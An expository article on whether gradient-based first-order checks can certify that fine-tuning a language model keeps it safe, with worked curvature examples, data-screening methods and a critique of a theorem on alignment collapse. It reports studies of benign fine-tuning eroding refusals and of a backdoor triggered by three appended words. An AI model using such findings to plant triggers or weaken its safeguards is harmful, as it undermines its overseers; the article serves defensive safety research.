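# Whether first-order checks can certify that an update to a learned system is safe

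## What a first-order check on an update measures

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and it usually continues after the model goes into use. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. They also use reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and they fix faults that users report. The same weights affect many behaviours, so an update meant to change one behaviour can alter others.

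When someone proposes an update to a model that has passed its safety tests, the cautious course is to run every test again. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) notes that regulators and internal auditors may insist on this, but that it is often impractical because the tests take too much computation or time, or need data the developer can no longer access. A first-order check is a less demanding substitute. It predicts the update's effect from slopes at the old weights, assuming that the model responds linearly, so that half the update has half the effect.

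Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe, so skipping the tests is risky even when the training data isn't hostile. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Before they trained it on harmless material, the model complied with 1.5% of malicious requests. That rose to 7.6% after five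 epochs of school mathematics and 14.5% after twenty, and to 28.5% and 45% after the same numbers of epochs on database code.

### The expansion behind the check

A model's weights θ are a list of numbers, sometimes billions of them. An update adds a change Δ, a list of the same length, to give new weights θ+Δ. The change may come from one training step or a whole training run. A safety loss S(θ) measures how badly the model violates a stated safety requirement, and lower values are safer.

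A first-order check relies on slopes, so S has to be smooth. The harmfulness rate that Qi and colleagues report is a count of verdicts, which changes in jumps and has no useful slope, so the check needs a smooth stand-in. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses, and the negative of that number can serve as S. The check's results then apply to this stand-in rather than to the harmfulness rate itself.

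The gradient g is the vector of slopes of S, one for each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as each weight moves. For a direction u of length one, uᵀHu is the curvature of S along u. With these in hand, the safety loss after the update is

S(θ+Δ) = S(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + R.

S(θ) is the old model's score, which the developer already has. The linear term gᵀΔ is the sum of each weight's slope times the change in that weight. Doubling the update doubles the linear term and quadruples the curvature term, ½ΔᵀHΔ. The remainder R holds everything else. It shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the update's length if the loss has three continuous derivatives near θ, which is the standard condition given in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026).

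A first-order check computes gᵀΔ, or some other linear approximation, and compares it with a tolerance. A second-order check adds the curvature term or an estimate of it. A behavioural test uses only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, not derivatives.

For a single finished update, the behavioural check can be the better choice. Anyone who has θ+Δ can evaluate S again on the same examples, which is exact for those examples and takes less compute than a gradient. The linear term is more useful when there are thousands of candidate updates, since one gradient works for all of them, or when the training run has not happened yet. It also helps trace damage to its source. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) applies it to individual fine-tuning samples. The inner product of a sample's gradient with the weight change between two models approximates the difference in that sample's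 loss, with an error of order ‖Δ‖², the squared length of the change.

A related expansion applies to the model's output probabilities. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they coincide. Between the old model's outputs and the new model's, it equals ½ΔᵀFΔ plus terms of third order, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F is the gradient of an output's log-probability multiplied by its own transpose, averaged over the outputs that the model produces. The expansion has no linear term because the divergence is at its minimum when Δ is zero. Springer and colleagues assume that the model already matches the ideal distribution of responses before fine-tuning. Under that assumption, the safety lost in fine-tuning equals an average KL divergence, so a first-order check returns zero for every update. The assumption is idealised,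 as they say, but a developer who trains hard for safety is pushing the model towards it.

The Fisher matrix measures how strongly a weight change moves a model's outputs, but not in which direction. If the starting model is not ideal, an update that makes it refuse more harmful requests also adds to the divergence from its original outputs.

### Two small calculations

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, with safety loss S = ½(100a² + 0.01b²), and the old weights are at the origin. Both slopes are zero there, so a first-order check predicts no change in the loss for any update, and every update passes. But changing a by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, which is ten thousand times the 0.00005 increase from changing b by the same amount.

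Weights can also matter in combination. With S = 100ab, moving either weight alone from the origin changes nothing, but moving both by 0.1 raises the loss by 1. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises this problem for pruning, the removal of selected weights, where a ranking by first-order scores can miss weights that matter only in combination. Limiting the change to a few weights does not remove the problem either, since the curvature may be concentrated in those weights.

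Suppose the slope along the update is 0.1 and the curvature is 50. A step of length s then has a linear term of 0.1s and a curvature term of 25s². The two are equal at s = 0.004, where each contributes 0.0004. At a tenth of that length, the linear term is ten times the curvature term, and the check is fairly accurate. At ten times that length, the linear term is 0.004 and the curvature term is 0.04, so the check captures only about a tenth of the increase in loss. Whether curvature dominates therefore depends on the relative size of the two terms, not on the slope alone. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), an analysis of training on several domains in turn, makes the same point about models near a minimum of their loss.

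### Detecting a bad update and certifying a good one

A test detects unsafe updates if it flags some of them. It certifies safety if, under stated assumptions, every update that passes meets the safety requirement. A test can detect many unsafe updates and still fall far short of certifying safety, as Qi and colleagues showed for behavioural tests. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary refusals mixed with harmful examples that had three odd words at the end of each instruction. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the standard harmful instructions and 63.3% when the three words were added. It would have passed the standard benchmark, which had detected many other unsafe models.

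Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues formally define what certification requires. An update procedure is provably safe if, for every dataset it might receive, the expected violation after the update stays at or below a fixed threshold. Showing that the procedure is safe on typical datasets is therefore not enough. The definition doesn't require the update to achieve anything, so a procedure that never changes the weights satisfies it if the starting model already meets the threshold.

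A first-order check can meet a demand of this sort if we also know a bound L on how fast the gradient changes between θ and θ+Δ, so that moving the weights a distance r changes the gradient by at most Lr. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) writes the exact change in a general loss as the integral of the gradient's inner product with Δ along the segment from the old weights to the new, and the same formula gives the change in S. The check uses the gradient at θ for the whole segment. At a fraction α of the way along, the error is at most Lα‖Δ‖ in the gradient and therefore at most Lα‖Δ‖² in the inner product. Integrating over α from 0 to 1 gives a total error of at most (L/2)‖Δ‖².

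Let the margin be the distance between the old model's safety loss and the highest acceptable value. If

gᵀΔ + (L/2)‖Δ‖² ≤ margin,

the updated model meets the requirement as S expresses it. There is nothing approximate about this conclusion. It is often very conservative, though. In the first example L is 100, and with a margin of 0.1 the condition admits steps up to about 0.045 in any direction. Along b the true limit is about 4.5, a hundred times as far.

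Without L, the check controls only the linear term. *Diffusion-SDPO*, a 2025 method for training image generators on pairs of preferred and rejected images, provides this kind of guarantee. It scales back part of each update so that, to first order, the loss on the preferred image does not rise. An appendix to the paper describes the guarantee as explicitly first order and adds that the Hessian governs how quickly the loss can curve back upward.

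For a large network, L is usually unknown. Some functions have no single L. The curvature of x⁴, for example, is 12x², which grows without limit, so L exists only on a bounded interval. *Adaptive Strategies in Non-convex Optimization* (2023) uses this example and reports that, when training deep networks, the local value can differ by orders of magnitude from one point to another. In *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues (2022) estimated the local value while training small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their measurements fitted a looser condition, in which curvature may grow with the size of the gradient, and the constants in that condition varied greatly between layers. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) still describes the assumption of a fixed L as potentially restrictive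 for neural networks.

Measuring more points does not fix this, because the steepest rate of change found in a sample is a lower bound on L, and a certificate needs an upper bound. Tight upper bounds are hard to find. For the related problem of how fast a network's output can change with its input, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no efficient general method exists if P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) extend the hardness result even to a network with one hidden layer and a convex output. Neither theorem covers changes to weights, and a certificate can use any valid upper bound instead of the exact constant. But a loose bound shrinks the permitted update, perhaps to a size too small for useful training. Elmecker-Plakolm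 and colleagues instead bound the safety measure over a whole region of weights.

### Where the straight line fails

The effect in both calculations above comes from the curvature of the safety loss along the update, and it remains even when the final Δ is known exactly. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* shows that the change in loss exactly equals gᵀΔ plus ½‖Δ‖² times an average of the curvature along the update, weighted toward the start. A short update can therefore do real harm if the curvature in its direction is high.

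The training loss is also curved, which bends the path that the weights take over many steps. Suppose the training loss is −b − ab, and S is again ½(100a² + 0.01b²). At the origin, gradient descent moves the weights only along b, the harmless direction. As b grows, the training loss acquires a slope along a. In the limit of very small steps, after a training time of 0.1 the weights are near a = 0.005 and b = 0.1. The movement along a raises S by 0.00125, which is 25 times as much as the movement along b does. Springer and colleagues give the general form, in which the displacement over a training time t is −t times the initial training gradient, plus t²/2 times the rate at which that gradient changes along its own direction. Their theorem on the drift of fine-tuned models into safety-sensitive directions depends on the second term.

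A check made before training uses only the initial training gradient, so it misses the bend in the training path entirely. A check made afterwards uses Δ, which includes the bend, but may still misestimate the effect on S because it leaves out the curvature of S. Developers who rerun a first-order check at every step can see each new direction as it comes up, but the errors of the individual steps can still add up.

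Updating a policy, the rule by which a system picks actions or words given what it observes, can also change the situations the system meets. Suppose a warehouse robot never enters the workshop under its old policy, but the new policy sends it there with probability x, where it acts unsafely with probability y. The added risk is xy. If both are 0.1, the added risk is 0.01. Halving the policy change halves both x and y, which cuts the risk to a quarter, so the effect is second order. A test that replays situations the old policy met includes no workshop visits, so it gives no information about y, however many situations it replays. A language model that acts over several turns has the same problem, because what it writes becomes part of what it reads next.

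### Measuring curvature in one direction

The obvious obstacle to a second-order check is the size of the Hessian, which has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. *OFMU* (2025), a paper on removing learned material from models, rules out building the matrix because the time and memory required both grow with the square of the number of weights.

A check on one update doesn't need the matrix. It needs the product HΔ, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights start to move along Δ. Formally, for any vector v,

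Hv = d/dα ∇S(θ+αv), taken at α = 0.

*The EM algorithm and the Laplace Approximation* (2014) credits the method to a 1994 paper by Barak Pearlmutter. Software differentiates the gradient computation once more along Δ and returns HΔ, a vector with one entry per weight. The curvature term is half the inner product of HΔ with Δ. In the first example, Δ = (0.1, 0) and HΔ = (10, 0), so the inner product is 1 and the curvature term is 0.5, as found before.

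*Neural Nets with a Newton Conjugate Gradient Method on Multiple GPUs* (2022) says that multiplying the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, by a vector takes two backpropagations, the backward passes that compute gradients, while computing the full matrix would take one for each weight. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a different count for the product, about twelve evaluations of the function. By either count, the product takes a moderate multiple of the computation in an ordinary pass through the model.

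In practice, the fast attention routines in current language models typically lack the second derivatives that the method requires, as Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*. Finding the direction of greatest curvature is harder still than measuring curvature along a given direction, because the search may take hundreds of Hessian-vector products and can fail to converge. Most earlier studies of the greatest curvature were therefore limited to models with about 10 million weights. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also treats the true Hessian spectrum of a billion-weight model as infeasible to compute. It instead uses a proxy that perturbs the weights, and checks it against the true value on a model with 14 million weights.

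Kalra and colleagues offer a substitute for the Hessian-vector product. They move the weights along a training update by trial step sizes and look for the smallest step at which the loss rises, which takes five or six forward passes. The loss can differ from the one that produced the update. They measured how sharply the loss on general text responds to fine-tuning on mathematics, and a safety loss S could be used in place of the text loss. But the method would work badly in the first example, where the weights start at a minimum of S. Even the smallest step along a curved direction raises the loss there, so the critical step size is zero and the measure has no finite value. A Hessian-vector product can still measure the curvature at that point.

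A curvature measurement holds only at the point where it is taken. In the published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, Kalra and colleagues found that the curvature of the training loss along the update fell early on and then rose through the rest of training. A curvature measured at one checkpoint can therefore be too low for the next. Even within a single large update, the curvature at the starting weights θ may differ from the average along the line to the updated weights, and that average determines the damage.

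## Screening fine-tuning data with gradients and activations

Before training, a developer has the starting weights and a dataset but no weight change Δ to examine. A first-order check is still possible because each training example has a gradient that shows which way it would push the weights. If a small part of the dataset causes most of the damage, the developer can find that part and remove it. Reading the examples is a poor substitute, since examples that weaken a model's refusals often look harmless.

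### Gradient matching

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, developed an early method of this kind, called gradient matching. It starts from ten harmful requests, each paired with one answer that complies and one that refuses. These pairs serve as reference examples. The method then has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the training loss at the starting weights for every reference and every candidate training example, counting only the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of each response.
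2. Scale the gradients to length one. Without this, the ranking favoured short responses.
3. Average the gradients of the complying answers to get g_harm, and those of the refusals to get g_safe.
4. Score each candidate z, whose gradient is g(z), and rank the candidates by score:

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product.

The score is another form of the linear term gᵀΔ. One step of gradient descent on z, with learning rate η, changes the weights by Δ = −ηg(z). Let the safety loss S be the average loss on the refusals minus the average loss on the complying answers, so that S rises when refusals become less likely or complying answers more likely. The gradient of S is then g_safe − g_harm, and its inner product with Δ is η times the score. Leaving aside the scaling in step 2, a high score predicts, to first order, that one small step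 on z will make the model less safe.

Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of S is (2, 1). Example A has the gradient (−3, −4) and example B has (5, 0), so both gradients have length 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A moves the weights by (0.03, 0.04) and raises S by 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, to first order. A step on B moves them by (−0.05, 0) and lowers S by 0.10.

An example with the gradient (3, −6) looks harmless because its linear term is zero, but curvature can still make its step damaging, as in the earlier calculations. A low score therefore doesn't establish that an example is safe.

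He and colleagues tested their ranking by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the examples it selected, 100 at a time, and then giving the model 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table below gives the share of answers with the worst grade, averaged over five runs. Before fine-tuning, that share was zero.

| Source of the 100 examples | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
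|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 53.3% | 8.2% | 17.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.4% | 41.0% | 19.4% |

The highest-ranked Alpaca examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave 65.8%. Nearly half of the highest-ranked examples were requests for a list. When He and colleagues rewrote the responses of randomly chosen examples as lists, the share of worst-graded answers rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, which suggests that format caused much of the damage. The selected examples also worked on other models. Gemma-7B-Instruct reached 48.8% after training on the Alpaca examples picked for Llama-2, compared with 34.2% for random ones.

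This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the ranking came before the training. It is less clear how well the method would work on a wholly new dataset, because He et al. appear to have chosen parts of the design, including the use of refusals as references, after simpler versions gave odd results on Alpaca and Dolly.

The lowest-ranked examples matter most to a developer who wants assurance, and the results for them are mixed. In Dolly, they reduced safety more than random examples did, although results varied enough between runs that the difference could be due to chance. In all three datasets, training on the lowest-ranked 100 still left the model less safe than before training.

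The ranking also depends heavily on the reference examples. With complying answers as the only references, the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than the highest-ranked, the reverse of what the method predicts. The figures were 53.1% and 46.6% in Alpaca, and 47.9% and 4.9% in Dolly. In another comparison, cutting the harmful references from ten to five reduced the damage done by the top-ranked examples from 54.8% to 17.1%. Ranking with five references missed many of the examples found with ten.

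The scores are also limited because each is computed at the starting weights, as if its example were the only one in the run. In practice, a training step averages the gradients of a whole batch. A batch of A and B above has an average gradient of (1, −2), whose inner product with (2, 1) is zero, so to first order the two effects cancel. He and colleagues found that the top-ranked mathematics examples did much less harm in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20. They attribute this to large batches matching any single gradient less closely. For the same number of epochs, larger batches also mean fewer steps, which may account for some of the difference. He and colleagues suggest computing gradients at several points during training so that the ranking reflects the changing weights.

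### Filtering a whole dataset

Gradients for a large model take up a lot of memory, and early work used small datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compressed each example's gradient to 64 numbers per layer and used only the last four blocks of the network. This let them score all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses.

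Training on the remaining data reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated search for text that breaks a model's refusals, by up to 22% across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Screening with the method of He and colleagues or with a language model as judge produced smaller reductions. The models' general ability stayed about the same or improved.

Reddy and colleagues started from LoRIF, which corrects each score for curvature by multiplying by an inverse Hessian. They dropped the correction because they needed only to rank the examples, not to estimate how much each one would change the loss. This reason isn't quite enough by itself, since the correction weights directions differently and can therefore change the ranking. But the filter worked well without it, so a first-order score can be useful in practice even where curvature is known to matter.

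A simpler filter, from *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), uses only the length of each example's gradient and ignores its direction. In every batch, it first discards examples with an unusually high or low loss. From the rest, it keeps the examples whose gradients are closest to the median length, enough to make up a fifth of the original batch. The method needs no harmful or safe reference examples, but training takes about one and a half times as long.

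Three models were fine-tuned on four tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The figures below are attack success rates (the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer), averaged over the four stages and three runs.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Median-length gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
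| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The rates varied a lot from stage to stage, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points for the filtered Llama model. The filter still beat random selection on all three models (two Qwen and one Llama). Keeping the examples with the shortest gradients was even safer on all three, but it lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

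Gradient length could matter because a longer gradient permits a longer step, and the linear term can be no larger than the length of the step times the length of the safety gradient. If that were the whole explanation, clipping long gradients should work about as well as removing the examples. Bach and colleagues tried clipping on Qwen2.5, and the best clipping value gave an attack success rate of 31.2%, compared with 10.2% for selection. They conclude that the problem comes from particular examples rather than the size of the steps. The comparison is not clean, because they trained with AdamW, an optimiser that already rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so clipping changes the steps less than it would under plain gradient descent.

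Classification tasks and closed questions made up about 44% of the examples with long gradients. Answers in the long-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the median group. An aligned model tends to write at length, so a short target produces a large error. Bach and colleagues found this preference for short responses useful, whereas He and colleagues had scaled their gradients to length one to remove it.

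However, their filter doesn't distinguish A from B in the example above, because the two gradients are equally long, so it would treat a damaging example and a protective one the same way. Bach and colleagues also compared the direction of gradients with the direction from the aligned model back to its pretrained weights. They found only modest correlations, of 0.18 to 0.41, and only in certain parts of the final layer.

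### When small updates must spill over

Both kinds of filter are based on the assumption that a developer can avoid side effects by choosing the right data. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that under certain conditions some side effects are unavoidable, no matter how little the weights change.

Their argument uses the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its weights for a given input. When the model trains on a few examples with a squared loss, gradient descent starts by moving the weights along combinations of the rows of those examples' Jacobians. These combinations make up the fine-tuning tangent space. The overlap γ is defined using a separate set of inputs whose outputs should stay the same. If the weights move one unit in any direction within the tangent space, the mean squared change in those outputs is at least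 γ², to first order.

Let r be the size of the error that fine-tuning has to correct, and let σ be the largest factor by which a weight change can alter the outputs on the fine-tuning examples. In a linear model the weights must then move at least r/σ to correct the error. Multiplying this distance by γ and squaring gives a lower limit on the mean squared change elsewhere. The theorem extends the result to non-linear models:

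spillover ≥ c(γr/σ)²,

where spillover is half the mean squared change in the outputs and c is a fixed constant. It requires gradient descent to fit the examples, the initial error to be small, and the Jacobians to change slowly near the starting weights. These conditions keep the weights close to where they began, so the linear approximation stays accurate. A common precaution against side effects, keeping the update small, is thus part of what makes the proof work.

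A linear model shows why the distance between inputs is a poor predictor of spillover. Suppose the output is the inner product of two weights with a two-number input, and the model is fine-tuned to raise its output on (1, 0) by 1. Gradient descent adds 1 to the first weight and doesn't change the second. The output on (10, 0), which is 9 units away from (1, 0), rises by 10, while the output on (0, 1), only about 1.4 units away, doesn't change. In experiments on linear and simple non-linear models, Awasthi and colleagues found that distance between inputs didn't predict spillover, which tracked the overlap even when they penalised movement of the weights.

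The theorem uses a mostly first-order argument to prove that outputs will change, but a safety certificate has to show that they will not change for the worse. An overlap of zero does not show safety either, because γ depends on the direction with the least effect and training may use a different one. For the same reason, the bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. The theorem also covers squared loss, while language models normally train with cross-entropy.

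### Forecasts from activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Collecting them takes less computation than collecting gradients because it needs no backward pass. He and colleagues also ranked examples by how closely their activations matched those of harmful examples. This ranking did slightly better than gradients on Alpaca, where the top 100 examples gave 71.0%, but worse on Dolly, at 31.8%. On school mathematics the order was reversed, with 18.3% for the highest-ranked examples and 47.3% for the lowest. They point out that activations have no direct connection to the weight update, so a good match on one dataset may not carry over to another.

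*Persona vectors* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a more targeted method. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait. The paper covers evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The researchers find each direction by comparing a model's activations when it shows the trait with its activations when it does not (The Decoder, *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*).

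Anthropic's persona vector method screens a dataset by calculating a "projection difference", which estimates how far training on it would push the model towards a given trait. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic let you decode and direct* describes this measure as highly predictive of the shift after training and suggests that developers use it to flag datasets beforehand. The measure suits screening because it compares whole datasets, but it covers only traits for which someone has already found a vector. DataShield, a 2026 method that Reddy and colleagues summarise, applies a similar idea to individual documents, ranking them by their shift along a direction that separates compliance from refusal.

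Other researchers have tried to forecast emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how safe its answers to each question would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation on questions left out of the fit. This result shows which questions are vulnerable, but the predictions were not tested on unseen training datasets. Activations on the questions alone could not distinguish a harmful dataset from a safe one, because they are the same whatever data the developer plans to use. The Overlap Score of Springer and colleagues takes the planned fine-tuning into account.

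Gradients offer another way to screen data, though the evidence so far is mostly correlational. Reddy and colleagues compared gradients from 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model. But they calculated these figures using models that were already misaligned and harmful answers those models had produced, so a developer could not have made the same comparison before training.

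*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares the gradients that identical insecure code produces under different prompts, in a model that has not yet had the harmful training. Gradients from prompts that presented the code as teaching material were often orthogonal or opposed to gradients from prompts that did not. However, Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before comparing them. If that mean covered both groups, the subtraction alone would make the group averages point in opposite directions. Giordani does not claim definitive causal proof.

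Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, made the most direct test of a first-step forecast, using a single model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf predicted changes in a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, on questions unrelated to the training data. The forecast was the inner product of the margin's gradient with the first training step, and Nadaf compared it with the margin's actual change over up to 375 steps. The correlation across groups of questions was 0.77 to 0.80, but Nadaf acknowledges that most of it arose because some margins move easily under any training.

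The score was much less successful at separating dangerous datasets from safe ones. Ordinary chat data scored higher than insecure code, 0.0233 against 0.0192 after adjusting for gradient length. Insecure code scored about 7% higher than the same code presented as educational, but models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers more often, 4.5% to 8.0% of the time against 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on the insecure version. The score therefore ranked these two datasets in the wrong order, although the rates are low and the difference between them may not be reliable.

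A single misalignment rate may also be too coarse a target. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned versions of eight models across thirteen datasets and reports that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

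## Harmless fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals

Filtering out the most damaging examples reduces the harm from fine-tuning but doesn't remove it. He et al. found that fine-tuning on even the examples they ranked least damaging made the model less safe. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer et al. propose that because the training loss is curved, a training run can start in a harmless direction and then turn towards a harmful one. If this happens in practice, even an accurate check of the first gradient can't show that a training run is safe.

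### Why a random update looks harmless

Springer and colleagues begin with a reason to expect harmless fine-tuning to preserve a model's safety. Suppose a model has n weights, and its safety depends on only d of the n directions in which they can move. A random update spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all n directions, so a fraction d/n of it falls in the sensitive ones. With 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that fraction is one in 7 million. If the model starts at its safest point, harm grows with the square of the movement along the sensitive directions, so a random update should do about one seven-millionth as much harm as an equally long update entirely along them.

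More generally, Springer and colleagues prove that a random update of length η causes an expected harm of (η²/2n) tr F, plus third-order terms. F is the Fisher matrix of the model's responses to safety-related requests, and its trace, tr F, is the total curvature over all directions.

Fine-tuning updates are not random. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps of training on ordinary instructions. They also cite evidence that altering a particular 3% of a model's weights destroys its safety, while altering a random 3% has almost no effect.

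This evidence rules out the random update as a model of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that curvature is what weakens refusals. The gradient might overlap with the sensitive directions from the first step, in which case checking that gradient could reveal the problem. Springer and colleagues' theorem covers the harder case, in which the first gradient has almost no overlap with those directions.

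### Three conditions and a quartic law

An eigenvector of F is a direction that F stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. The d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace. The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies in this subspace and discards the rest. Let h be the gradient of the training loss at the starting weights θ*, and K the Hessian of that loss. Springer and colleagues state three conditions, which they jointly name the Alignment Instability Condition:

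1. Safety depends on few directions. The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. Training starts almost at right angles to those directions, so that ‖Ph‖ ≤ ε.
3. The curvature of the training loss turns the path towards them, so that ‖F^½PKh‖ ≥ γ.

F^½ is the matrix whose square is F. For a small weight change v, the harm is half of ‖F^½v‖², so γ measures the turn in units that reflect how sensitive the model is.

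The rate of drift follows from the expansion of the training path given earlier. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the weights start with velocity −h. The gradient then changes at a rate of −Kh, so the acceleration is +Kh, and after a training time t the displacement is

θ(t) − θ* = −th + ½t²Kh + O(t³).

The second condition means that the first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace. The other term contributes at least ½γt² after weighting by F^½. Half the square of that is γ²t⁴/8, so the drift grows as t² and the harm as t⁴. Training for twice as long multiplies the harm by 16. Springer and colleagues use this quartic growth to explain why safety seems to collapse suddenly, since the harm stays close to zero for a while and then climbs steeply.

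A variant of the earlier two-weight example shows the quartic growth. Let the training loss be −b + 0.5ab and the safety loss S = 50a², and start at the origin. After a short time t, b is about t and the slope of the training loss along a is about 0.5t. This pushes a to about −0.25t², and S rises to 3.125t⁴. To leading order the harm is 0.0003 at t = 0.1 and 3.1 at t = 1. (The exact value at t = 1 is 3.26.)

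A first-order check made before training predicts no harm, because the harm S has zero slope at the origin. Adding the curvature of S to the check would not help, because the predicted path follows a straight line along b, and S is zero everywhere on that line. After training, ½ΔᵀFΔ gives the harm exactly because S is quadratic here, with Δ the actual change in the parameters and F the curvature matrix of S.

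This small case is enough to prove that a first gradient at right angles to the sensitive directions does not certify a training run as safe. Springer and colleagues make the stronger claim that the loss of safety is structurally inevitable under their three conditions, and that claim requires the full theorem to hold.

### Gaps in the theorem

The main text gives the quartic law as a lower bound proportional to λγ²t⁴. The factor λ should not be there, since γ already includes the Fisher weighting, and the appendix proof ends with γ²t⁴ alone. In the two-weight case, λ is 100 and γ is 10 × 0.5 = 5, so γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct 3.125t⁴. Doubling S to 100a² doubles the harm, but it also doubles both λ and γ², so the main text's formula would give four times the harm. For a fixed model, an unspecified constant could absorb the extra factor, but the error would mislead anyone who used the law to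 compare models of different sharpness.

The main text bounds the weighted drift below by ½γt² − εt, minus terms of order t³, where ε is the small overlap. Before t = 2ε/γ this bound is negative and therefore useless. The appendix multiplies the linear term by the square root of F's largest eigenvalue, which makes the term larger and the bound useful only later. Adding −0.01a to the training loss above shows that the larger term is necessary. Then a is about 0.01t − 0.25t², which returns to zero at t = 0.04, and the harm vanishes at that moment. The main text's formula gives a threshold of 0.004, which is ten times too early.

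A more serious gap concerns the terms left out of the safety loss. The proof bounds the harm below by half the squared drift minus an error of order ‖Δ‖³. Since the update's length grows in proportion to t, that error can be as large as t³. This exceeds t⁴ when t is small, so the quartic bound doesn't follow.

The left-out terms can cancel most of the harm. This happens if S is replaced by 50(a + 0.25b²)², the KL divergence for a model that draws its output from a normal distribution with mean 10(a + 0.25b²) and variance 1. This S has the same slopes and curvature at the origin as the original, so all three conditions hold with the same λ and γ. But on the training path, a is near −0.25t² and b is near t, so a + 0.25b² is zero to leading order. The harm grows only as t⁸ and is about 0.013 at t = 1 instead of 3.26. If S were 50(a − 0.25b²)², the harm would be about four times the original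 figure for small t.

The problem is that the sensitive direction turns as b grows. Springer and colleagues discuss this turning in an appendix and say it affects only constant factors and lower-order corrections. However, it subtracts ρt² from the drift, a term of the same order as the drift itself, and their corollary requires γ to be larger than ρ. The example above fails this requirement when ρ is estimated by their method, and the main text doesn't include the requirement among the three conditions.

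In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues use the same quadratic term to define a set of updates that preserve alignment. They use the usual second-order approximation, ½ΔᵀFΔ, for the harm of an update Δ, and accept updates for which it is small. In the modified example, changing b by 1 has a predicted harm of zero but an actual harm of 3.125. Such a set can certify an update only if it comes with a bound on the terms the approximation omits.

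The theorem also assumes that the starting model is already ideal, so every slope of the safety loss is zero. An appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker condition, that the harm of any small update is at least ½ΔᵀFΔ minus a cubic error. But that condition still forces the slopes to be zero, because if any slope were nonzero, a small enough step downhill would improve safety by more than the cubic error allows.

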